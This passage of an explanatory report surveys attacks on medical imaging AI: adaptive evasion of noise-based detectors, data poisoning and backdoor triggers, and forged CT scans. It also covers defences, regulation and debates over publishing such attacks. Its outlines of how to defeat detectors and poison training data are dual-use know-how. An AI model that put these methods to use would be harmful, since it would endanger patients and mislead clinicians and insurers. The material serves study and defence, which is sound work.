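A bigger problem is that their attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, leaving the score just past the cut-off, where a little noise can push it back. A real attacker could keep going. In the linear example, an attack with the full budget of one grey level moved the score from −1 to 0.97. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would typically move it by only 0.07 in either direction, the same as on a clean image, so the detector would be useless. Deep networks are more complex, but Han, Hu and colleagues found 1,000 noisy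 variants of one altered heart tracing that all still fooled their network.

An adaptive attacker would look for a change that survives the noise by maximising

the average over η of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ + η), *y*),

where η is the random noise that the detector adds. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska didn't test this. Earlier in the paper, they say only that the detector's resistance depends on how hard it is to design a perturbation that survives noise, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their conclusion. They also concede that it would be less effective against patches. The idea has failed before. In 2019 Kevin Roth and colleagues proposed a detector that also measured how noise changes a model's scores, and in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated it with an adaptive attack, along with 12 other defences.

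In a convincing test, independent researchers would receive the detector's code, noise level and threshold, and could use the whole perturbation budget in their attacks. They would report how many images were misdiagnosed and also passed the detector, for several budgets and a fixed rate of false alarms. Failure of their best attacks would be good evidence that the detector is hard to defeat, though only a mathematical proof could show that no attack exists.

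### What a proof can guarantee

Certified robustness provides such a proof for a particular image, guaranteeing that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. In the linear model, the healthy patient's score is −1, and changing every pixel by up to ε can raise it by at most 50,176 × 0.01 × ε, or 501.76ε. The answer therefore can't change if ε is below 1/501.76, about half a grey level.

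Deep networks need another method, and a common one is randomised smoothing. The software makes thousands of copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and returns the classifier's most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no change with an L2 norm smaller than

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter that answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer to a noisy copy, which must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The software can only estimate *p* from a sample, so in practice the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

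If σ is 0.25 and *p* is 97.7%, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2 and *R* is 0.5. Changing all 50,176 pixels by one grey level has an L2 norm of 224/255, or 0.88, so the guarantee doesn't cover even that change. To cover it with the same noise, *p* would have to be about 99.98%. More noise could extend the guarantee, but σ = 0.25 is already a quarter of the range from black to white and might hide a small nodule. Dong and colleagues raise a similar concern about defences that filter an image before diagnosis, because the signs of disease may occupy only a few pixels.

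The guarantee also means only that the model's answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong, so a model that called every patient healthy would pass. The guarantee doesn't cover a conspicuous patch, a different photograph or a tumour that someone has added to the scan.

### Protecting the image outside the model

*The Integrity of Medical AI* (Mirsky, 2022) argues that conventional security protects medical images better than algorithmic defences. The hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues supports this. Encrypting the network traffic would have kept an intruder from adding forged tumours or invisible noise to scans on their way to the archive, without making any diagnosis less accurate. Encryption of the traffic would not have stopped someone with a valid password from altering a scan already in the archive.

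A digital signature can reveal whether an image has been altered since the scanner captured it. The scanner first calculates a hash, a short string of numbers that depends on the whole file. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different hash, so software can detect changes that no doctor could see. In their 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a hash at the moment of capture so that an insurer could check it later. Because an intruder might replace both the image and its hash, the scanner should also sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that scanner and has not changed since. If the signature also covers the patient's identity and the time, substituting an old image or another patient's becomes much harder.

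A signature can't show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. A clinic could put an adversarial patch on the lens, photograph a printed picture or submit the most favourable of five photographs, and every file would have a valid signature. Hospital software also resizes and compresses images for legitimate reasons, which changes the hash, so each program would have to sign its own version. A clinic that extracted the secret key from its camera could also sign a forgery.

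Mirsky's argument is therefore stronger for a hospital trying to keep out an intruder than for an insurer dealing with a dishonest clinic. A camera that keeps a signed record of every exposure would at least let the insurer see cherry-picking. Doctors could still choose an angle for good reasons, which matters if, as Slee argues, they sometimes need to work around a wrong decision.

### Protecting the training data

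Signatures can also show whether someone has changed a training image since it was captured, but they can't show whether its label is right. For that, developers need data provenance, a record of where each example came from and who labelled or edited it. Abtahi and colleagues write that hospital archives often lack such records. They also warn that existing quality checks look for accidental mislabelling and technical faults, not for deliberate manipulation.

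Provenance, the record of where data came from, makes it easier to screen for poison. In one scenario, a hospital contributes 20,000 of the million examples in a training set, and 250 of the hospital's examples are poisoned. These make up 0.025% of the whole set but 1.25% of the hospital's share. A developer who checks each hospital's data separately is therefore more likely to find them, and can remove everything from a suspect source. But provenance doesn't reveal a trusted employee who enters false data under their own name, at least until someone has a reason to look.

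Developers can also look for poisoned images by examining the trained model's internal features. If pneumonia X-rays with a white square are labelled "normal", the model learns to classify them by the square and may represent them differently from real normal X-rays. Activation clustering looks for such a separate group among images with the same label. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and flags the images furthest along it. Both methods work best when the features of poisoned images differ clearly from those of clean images, so an attacker can try to make them similar. The methods may also flag images of a rare form of disease, and removing those images would make the model worse for patients who have it.

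Alber, Yang and colleagues checked the output of language models, which doesn't require finding the poisoned documents in the training data. Their software compared the models' medical statements with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It can't verify claims that the database doesn't cover.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with those of its earlier versions and of models from other suppliers. Radiologists would review cases where the models disagreed. This could reveal a newly poisoned model, but not if all the models had learned from the same poisoned data. The researchers say they have not tested the system or worked out what it would cost. They add that privacy rules make it harder to compare records across patients and hospitals, although US and EU law both allow some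 analysis for security.

Re-testing a model after every update can reveal many kinds of poisoning. A developer can run the old and new versions on a set of images that nobody involved in training has seen, and investigate any answers that have changed. This would reveal a shifted cut-off, like the one in the lesion example, if the set contained enough borderline cases, but it would miss a backdoor unless the images happened to include its trigger.

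### What the FDA asks for

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most only had to be "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. A 2022 US law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Their makers must provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure and have a plan for dealing with weaknesses discovered after the devices go on sale. The FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity in February 2026. But the law concerns cybersecurity in general and sets no test for adversarial examples or poisoned data.

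The FDA addresses AI more directly in a January 2025 draft guidance, which lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected their data, keep test data away from the model's developers, and explain any differences between the tested and released versions. Where the risk justifies it, they should test how the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". The draft doesn't specify a perturbation budget or require an adaptive attack, so two manufacturers could both report that their models are robust after very different tests.

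Even these recommendations are not in force. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the draft as neither final nor for implementation. The FDA put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. That list is for documents the agency will publish "as resources permit", according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the following year. As of December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have issued the final version.

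The FDA's guidance on updates is already final. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can describe future changes to a model and the tests it will run on them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This makes it easier to repair a vulnerable model, but the planned tests will catch poisoned data only if someone has designed them to.

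Rules for generative AI, which includes language models, are less developed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any medical device based on generative AI as of June 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate and monitor such devices. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper had received more than 500 comments by November, with conflicting advice. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to read referral letters may therefore have no FDA test of prompt injection to rely on.

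The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. A program that checks insurance claims probably doesn't count, because its purpose is to decide on payment, not to diagnose or treat patients. If so, the FDA's rules don't cover the setting where people have the clearest motive to cheat.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's draft specifies how large a change a model must withstand.

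This duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new compliance dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 15: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to Cooley. Until then, manufacturers must still follow the EU's general rules for medical devices, which cover information security but were not written with adversarial examples in mind.

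Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards they need before the rules apply. These standards could matter more than the wording of Article 15. If a standard requires only resistance to FGSM, a developer could comply with a model that PGD defeats. If it requires adversarial training for every classifier, some patients could lose more from missed diagnoses than they gain from protection against attacks.

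### Was it right to wait?

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues asked whether regulators should act before attacks appeared or wait until they understood the problem better. Early rules might slow down useful tools and commit everyone to defences that don't work, but waiting might leave hospitals dependent on vulnerable systems that are expensive to replace.

Experience since 2019 mostly supports waiting to require defences inside the model. Researchers have not confirmed any attack on a diagnostic model in patient care, and adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. A 2019 rule requiring a particular detector would probably have given hospitals false confidence, and compulsory adversarial training could have made some models less accurate. But the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that waiting was safe.

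The argument for waiting is much weaker for encryption, signatures and provenance records. These also protect against forged scans and ordinary mistakes, and they are useful even if nobody predicts the next attack. They are hard to add later, because hospitals keep scanners for many years and nobody can reliably reconstruct where old training data came from. Regulators could require them now and leave the choice of algorithmic defence open, while asking manufacturers to publish the results of adaptive attacks on their models.

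## What do these attacks show about reliability in ordinary use?

Perhaps few hospitals will ever face someone trying to fool their AI, but all of them produce blurred images, replace scanners and treat patients with unusual anatomy. Researchers disagree about whether laboratory attacks reveal anything about a model's reliability under these ordinary conditions.

One reassuring interpretation is that these attacks show very little about reliability in ordinary use. An attacker coordinates changes to thousands of pixels, and the same combination almost never occurs by chance. *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) calls such changes unlikely in natural conditions and also tests networks with rotations and zooms.

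A more worrying interpretation is that an attack proves the model relies on something no doctor would accept as evidence. A radiologist recognises a pneumothorax by the visible edge of the collapsed lung. If a faint pattern leaves that edge untouched but reverses the model's answer, the model can't have been relying on the edge alone. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) takes this view. It cites attacks that changed pixel values by about one grey level and reduced accuracy to 26% on CT, 24% on mammograms and 6% on MRI, and infers that models rely heavily on fine statistical patterns that clinicians can't see.

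In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson wrote that attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about medical AI. He was more worried about things such as new patient populations, accidental correlations in the data and discriminatory bias. But he also thought the attacks showed that models hadn't learned which changes to an image should leave the diagnosis the same.

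A fall in accuracy under attack isn't enough to determine how reliable a model is in ordinary use. The attack may exploit hidden patterns that the model uses to get ordinary cases right, or accidental quirks in its parameters that contribute nothing to its correct answers.

### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the hidden patterns do predict the label. Training rewards a model for using any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. Such a pattern improves the model's answers on clean images, but if a tiny change can reverse it, an attacker can use it to cause wrong answers.

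They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two labels, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if

the average of [ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] is also above zero,

where δ is any change within the budget. Suppose a measure of lung texture averages 0.3 in diseased patients and −0.3 in healthy ones. It is useful, because *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.3. If an attacker can shift the measure by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.2, and the measure points to the wrong diagnosis.

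To test whether models use such features, the researchers slightly altered small pictures of ten kinds of object so that a standard classifier mislabeled each one. They then replaced each picture's correct label with the classifier's wrong label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

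The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps recognise real cats. In a harder version, all pictures of one kind received the same wrong label, so anything visible in them would mislead the new classifier, but it still got 43.7% right.

If diagnostic models work the same way, some of their accuracy on clean images comes from fragile patterns, which would help explain why adversarial training lowers that accuracy.

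Several replies narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the alterations also added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. These traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the random-label experiment. They are a less convincing explanation for the accuracy in the harder version, where the visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

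*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples built to exploit only the quirks of one network. These examples fooled that network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the copy 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's examples recognised only 2.5% of real pictures, so the perturbations contained almost no useful information.

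Nakkiran's second experiment may matter more for medicine. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. Once the network had fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training early. Wrong labels are common in medical datasets, so some diagnostic models may be fragile because they have memorised these errors.

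Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant fragile features to explain every adversarial example, and later work supports a mixture of causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four extra copies of each network from different random starting points. They attributed an attack to a pattern in the data if the altered picture also changed the copies' answers, and to a bug if it changed only the original network's answer. Small perturbations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns in the data.

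Bugs, the adversarial examples designed not to transfer, were also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them, the network returned to the right answer for 86%, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95% of the time.

Even the patterns in the data may be less meaningful than they first appeared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these patterns remained useful under other training methods, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise from it. With the least favourable method, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy they reached with ordinary pictures, compared with 31% for networks trained on fragile features. They conclude that fragile features are closer to shortcuts than to real knowledge of the objects.

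Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that they arise because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another.

These experiments used everyday pictures, so applying their results to medicine is an inference. But a noise pattern that Wang, Yang and colleagues made using one pathology model also misled others, which suggests that the models relied on the same fragile feature. An attack that fools only one network is much weaker evidence that diagnostic models in general rely on the wrong features.

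### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Worst-case robustness is the share of images for which no permitted change can make the model's answer wrong. Probabilistic robustness is the share of plausible changes that leave the answer correct. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for one image as

*R*(*x*, ε) = Pr( *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* ),

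where δ is a random change no larger than ε. The user has to specify which changes are plausible and how likely each one is.

The linear model with 50,176 pixels can score 0% on worst-case robustness and 99% on probabilistic robustness. Suppose that every X-ray in the test set shows a healthy patient and scores −1, so the model labels them all correctly. Let each pixel become 49 grey levels brighter or darker at random, which would make the image look very grainy. The score typically moves by

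√50,176 × 0.01 × 49/255 ≈ 0.43.

The answer changes only if the score rises by 1, which is 2.3 times its typical movement and happens about 1% of the time. The model's probabilistic robustness is therefore about 99%, but its worst-case robustness is 0%, because an attacker can reverse every answer with a perturbation far smaller than the maximum allowed.

This seems to support the reassuring reading, but it depends on each pixel changing independently. Ordinary changes rarely work that way. A brighter exposure raises all the pixels together, and blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Suppose that 55% of the model's weights are positive and 45% are negative. If the whole image becomes six grey levels brighter, the score rises by

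50,176 × (0.55 − 0.45) × 0.01 × 6/255 ≈ 1.18.

A change in brightness that a technologist could cause by accident makes the model label every healthy patient as diseased, even though random noise barely affects it.

An average can also hide how the risk is spread across patients. A probabilistic robustness of 99% could mean that every patient has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, or that the model always fails on images from one scanner that produces 1% of all images. For an insurer, worst-case robustness is the better measure, because a dishonest clinic can choose the change to an image.

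### Blur, brightness and rotation

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao measured probabilistic robustness on small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly. ResNet-50, a larger network, did slightly better.

| Change to the image | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
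| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Motion blur more than halved ResNet-18's accuracy, though neither it nor the other changes were designed to fool the networks. These results come from one dataset and depend on how strong the researchers made each change. A pathologist might also struggle with a badly blurred image, but the study had no human readers for comparison. It also didn't measure worst-case robustness, so it can't show whether the networks most robust to attacks are also the most robust to blur.

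*MultiDentNet* (2026) describes similar failures in a classifier for mouth lesions. Its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 87.9% when the images were 20% brighter and to 83.6% when they had 20% more contrast. Strong random noise reduced it to 60.8%. Lower resolution made little difference.

Repeat photographs of the same skin lesion are a more realistic test. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks that distinguished melanomas from moles about as well as dermatologists did. The main model's answer changed between photographs for 24 (30%) of 79 lesions that a veterans' hospital had photographed more than once.

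The researchers then rotated and flipped single photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. At least one of these changes produced a wrong answer for 6.5 to 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset, even though the networks' training had included such changes. The networks' estimated probability of melanoma typically moved by only 1.4 percentage points, so many of the reversals probably involved lesions close to the cut-off.

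Young and colleagues counted a lesion if any of the changes reversed the answer, so these percentages are not the chance that one random photograph goes wrong. The test was a small worst-case search over ordinary changes. A clinic cherry-picking photographs would search the same way, and the 30% figure suggests that it would often have a choice of answers.

The model's confidence was not a reliable warning of errors either. On the veterans' hospital's photographs, its confidence implied 90.7% accuracy, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. Its confidence in a melanoma diagnosis was also as high for two other skin conditions, absent from its training data, as for real melanomas.

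Adversarial training only partly protects a model against ordinary changes in images, which suggests that attacks and ordinary changes don't expose exactly the same weakness. On everyday photographs, it made a classifier more resistant to fine-grained noise but reduced its accuracy on artificially fogged pictures from 86% to 55%. A developer who wants a model to tolerate blur or fog therefore has to test for them directly.

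### When the model uses the wrong evidence

Shortcut learning is when a model learns a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but has no reliable connection with the disease. In the best-known medical example, developers of Covid-19 models often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so a model could separate the two groups by the source of the image. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that such models relied partly on clues like printed markers and the patient's position, and performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

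In a simplified case, all the Covid-19 X-rays come from a hospital whose scanner prints an "R" in the corner, and all the others come from a hospital that prints no letter. A model that responds only to the letter would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on new images from these two hospitals. At a third hospital that prints an "R" on every X-ray, it would label everyone as infected, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

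The letter works like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody planted it. Standard attacks with a small perturbation budget could easily fail to reveal this problem, because changing each pixel by one grey level doesn't erase a printed letter. A model could therefore have excellent worst-case robustness and still detect no signs of the disease. Testing on images from another hospital is a better way to find such a shortcut.

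Shortcuts can also come from ordinary clinical habits. Young and colleagues cite evidence that surgical ink on the skin increases a model's false alarms for melanoma. This is likely because doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them.

Vision-language models can rely on what is usually true of human bodies instead of on the image. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of these models in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, using 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. They asked the models and three medical students the same simple questions, such as how many fingers or kidneys an image showed.

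| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 41% |
| Average of all 25 models | 71% | 28% |

When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. When a hand had more than five fingers, they counted five 74% of the time. The images were genuine and unaltered. Mayer and colleagues call them "natural adversarial" because they are easy for people but hard for models, though no attacker was involved.

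Larger models were no better. In one family, accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the smallest model and 25.9% for one with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Warning the models about rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points in seven of eight models and lowered it in the other. When the researchers instead primed the models toward unusual anatomy, the models began to fail on typical images. This is good evidence that prior expectations often influenced the answers more than the images did, though Mayer and colleagues found signs that the models also extracted too little information from the images.

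The kidney-counting test does not measure diagnosis, and it covers only a small part of human variation. When Mayer and colleagues asked three models about treatment instead, the pattern reversed and the models did better on rare anatomy. The models' reasoning suggested that they had simply chosen the more cautious option, which happened to be right for the unusual patients and wrong for the typical ones. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, and stronger ones released since then may do better.

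### What is known about products in clinical use

Most of these results come from research models, which a company might improve before selling a product. The few tests of commercial systems suggest that distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, is a practical problem for them too.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system at two NHS screening services in London. The AI read each new mammogram, but its answers did not affect any woman's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had chosen the recall cut-off using images from 2016, and it did not suit those from 2023.

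Adjusting the cut-off after about two weeks lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AUROC was 0.98 throughout, the same as in an earlier test on stored images. The system could still rank cancers above healthy breasts, but the old cut-off would have sent many healthy women for unnecessary tests.

An update to other equipment can have a similar effect. When a Scottish screening service upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the share of women that a commercial AI product would have recalled roughly tripled, although nobody had changed the AI. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a 2025 study in which the X-ray machine's settings affected radiologists' readings as well as the AI's.

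A system that is easy to fool on purpose can still be useful to patients on average in real care. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

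The evidence is less encouraging for skin cancer. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) tested SkinVision, an app certified for sale in Europe. It flagged only 41% of the lesions that dermatologists and two other AI devices together considered suspicious. Those judgements could also be wrong, so this does not mean the app missed 59% of cancers. The app flagged five of the six melanomas confirmed by laboratory tests, but six cases are too few to establish how reliable it is.

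According to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, the FDA authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care in 2024, but warned that there was little evidence of how well it detected cancer on darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes research in which dermatology AI performed worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases, though further training on suitable images reduced the gap.

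Independent tests of products appear to be scarce, and tests that use deliberate attacks scarcer still. One reason is that companies may refuse permission. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of attacks on eye-disease models, reports that no company agreed to let the researchers attack its commercial models, despite repeated requests and an explanation that the results could help improve the products. The researchers could have submitted altered photographs through a product's normal interface, but this would have been expensive, the company might have noticed a series of nearly identical pictures, and they could not have published the results. For most of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised, outsiders therefore probably can't tell whether they resist attacks any better than the research models do.

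## Should attacks on medical AI be published?

Researchers don't need permission to attack models they have trained themselves. When an attack works, they usually publish the method and results, and often the code. Both hospitals and dishonest clinics can learn from these papers.

### The case for publishing

In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson recalls that he wrote about medical attacks largely because senior decision-makers at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning but generally did not know that adversarial examples existed. An insurer that doesn't know about them can't ask whether the clinics that supply its images have a reason to manipulate them, or how much accuracy it would give up for protection. Finlayson also hoped to interest security researchers, who at the time thought more about self-driving cars than about health care.

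A short warning might have been enough for the insurers, but researchers who build defences need more detail because they have to test their defences against real attacks. Tramèr and colleagues could defeat 13 defences in 2020 because the developers had published how each one worked. If they had kept their methods private, hospitals might have paid for detectors that failed against anyone who understood them.

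Publishing the details of an attack also lets readers discount weak results. Curl and colleagues described their experiment fully enough for readers to see why its high transfer rates were misleading. If a company had announced the same rates without explaining how it got them, few people could have corrected the claim.

### The case for holding back

Published code lets people carry out an attack that they could not have developed themselves. Before CT-GAN, software that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it, a forger would probably have needed a skilled image editor. Mirsky and colleagues explain that even an expert would struggle to paint a convincing tumour into a three-dimensional scan, and that a nodule copied from another scan may look wrong because each scanner leaves its own pattern of noise. Their software does the work automatically in milliseconds and could run inside malware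 on a hospital network with no internet connection. They also report that another well-known type of neural network failed to add realistic cancers, so a forger would know not to try it.

Hospitals may be slow to respond. In 2019 a quick search by Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. *Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* points out that software updates occasionally stop medical devices from working properly. Doctors may know how often that happens but not how likely an attack is, so some may advise patients to skip the update. There is also no general fix for adversarial examples that hospitals could install.

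Publicity might also frighten patients or hospitals away from useful tools. Finlayson worried that readers would take the *Science* article out of context, and stressed that all its authors were optimistic about medical AI and did not want to slow it down. Doctors could also be harmed if insurers became more suspicious of them, which is part of Slee's complaint about portraying doctors as attackers.

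### Telling the maker first

Coordinated disclosure is the standard compromise in computer security between secrecy and immediate publication. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The planned publication gives the maker a reason to hurry, and users hear about the flaw when they can do something about it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why delaying publication suits ordinary software. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. A delay of about a month is therefore often enough.

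It is much harder to see how a waiting period before publication would work for a gradient attack. Suppose a researcher discovers that a faint perturbation reverses the diagnosis of almost any chest X-ray classifier built on ResNet-50. Many companies may have built products on that network, and the researcher has no list of them. The companies also could not simply install a fix, so nobody could say when the waiting period should end. If the researcher waited for a complete fix, the insurers might never hear of the problem.

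Coordinated disclosure works better when one organisation can fix the flaw. The curator of a poisoned dataset can remove the bad images and warn everyone who downloaded them. The developer of a pathology foundation model can alert the companies that build on it, even if retraining takes longer. After entering the hospital network, Mirsky and colleagues reported its weakness to the hospital and its supplier, and encryption was an obvious fix. But they had no comparable organisation to notify about their other finding, that radiologists believe forged scans.

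### The dispute over St. Jude's heart devices

On 25 August 2016, the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that hackers could interfere with pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec had found the flaws and chosen not to warn St. Jude. The two companies had arranged to profit if St. Jude's share price fell, and it dropped by as much as 10% that day, according to *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016).

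MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, told Bloomberg that her company feared St. Jude "would sweep this under the rug". She also argued that patients had a right to know about the risk, according to SecurityWeek. St. Jude's chief executive accused the two firms of "unnecessarily frightening patients", Healthcare Dive reported. In September St. Jude sued them for spreading false and misleading information, according to Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016).

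At first, outsiders could not tell who was right, because MedSec had released few technical details. Researchers at the University of Michigan produced the same error messages that MedSec had presented as evidence, but without any security flaw. They called the report inconclusive, not false. Muddy Waters' lawyers then retained a team of outside experts to check the claims. One of them, the cryptographer Matthew Green, writes in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that the team reproduced the most serious attack in less than three hours. Muddy Waters had money at stake and Green was paid for his time, so the test was not disinterested.

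Better evidence came in January 2017, after Abbott had bought St. Jude. St. Jude confirmed a flaw that MedSec had found in St. Jude's bedside transmitter and released a fix, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The FDA advised patients to keep using the transmitter because its health benefits outweighed the security risk, Fortune (2017) reported.

Abbott took longer to fix the pacemakers, releasing an update in August 2017, a year after the announcement. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credits MedSec with finding the flaws and warns that the update could, in the worst case, stop a pacemaker from working completely. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the update took about three minutes but required a visit to a health care provider, and that it applied to 465,000 devices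 implanted in the US. No attacker was known to have harmed a patient.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* describes a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. At that rate, almost 350,000 of the 465,000 devices would still have lacked the update after that visit. An update for the defibrillators followed in April 2018, about 20 months after the announcement. According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, patients whose devices could not accept it were offered the option of having the radio connection switched off.

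MedSec was right that the devices had serious flaws, but this doesn't prove that it had to bypass St. Jude, because nobody knows how the company would have responded to a private warning. MedSec's distrust has some support, because FDA investigators later found that Abbott's St. Jude subsidiary had not adequately addressed security concerns, according to Medtech Insight's *St. Jude, Short-Seller Wrestle Over Alleged Security Vulnerabilities*. Abbott and Muddy Waters settled the lawsuit.

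The profit motive gave people a reason to dismiss a warning that was largely correct. In Dark Reading's *MedSec/Muddy Waters & The Future Of IoT Security*, a researcher named Moe fears that the profit motive will also make companies less willing to trust researchers who come to them privately. Bone said she had no regrets but did not intend to do it again, according to Dark Reading's *Cardiac Implant Flaw Patched, But Holes Remain*.

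MedSec named the product but withheld the means of attacking it, and a year later CISA reported that there was still no public attack code. Researchers who attack medical AI, by contrast, have mostly released working code without naming a commercial product. This frightens fewer patients, but it gives no particular company a reason to act.

### What two research teams released

Finlayson and colleagues released code for attacks on their own research models. The attack method, PGD, was already public, and the code did not include any insurer's model. A dishonest clinic would still have had to find or build a model similar to the insurer's, so the release probably gave it little practical help.

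Mirsky and colleagues published the CT-GAN code, the tampered scans and a video of their test in a hospital that had given permission. They said they did so to let others reproduce the work and investigate further. They also listed countermeasures, including some that hospitals could adopt immediately.

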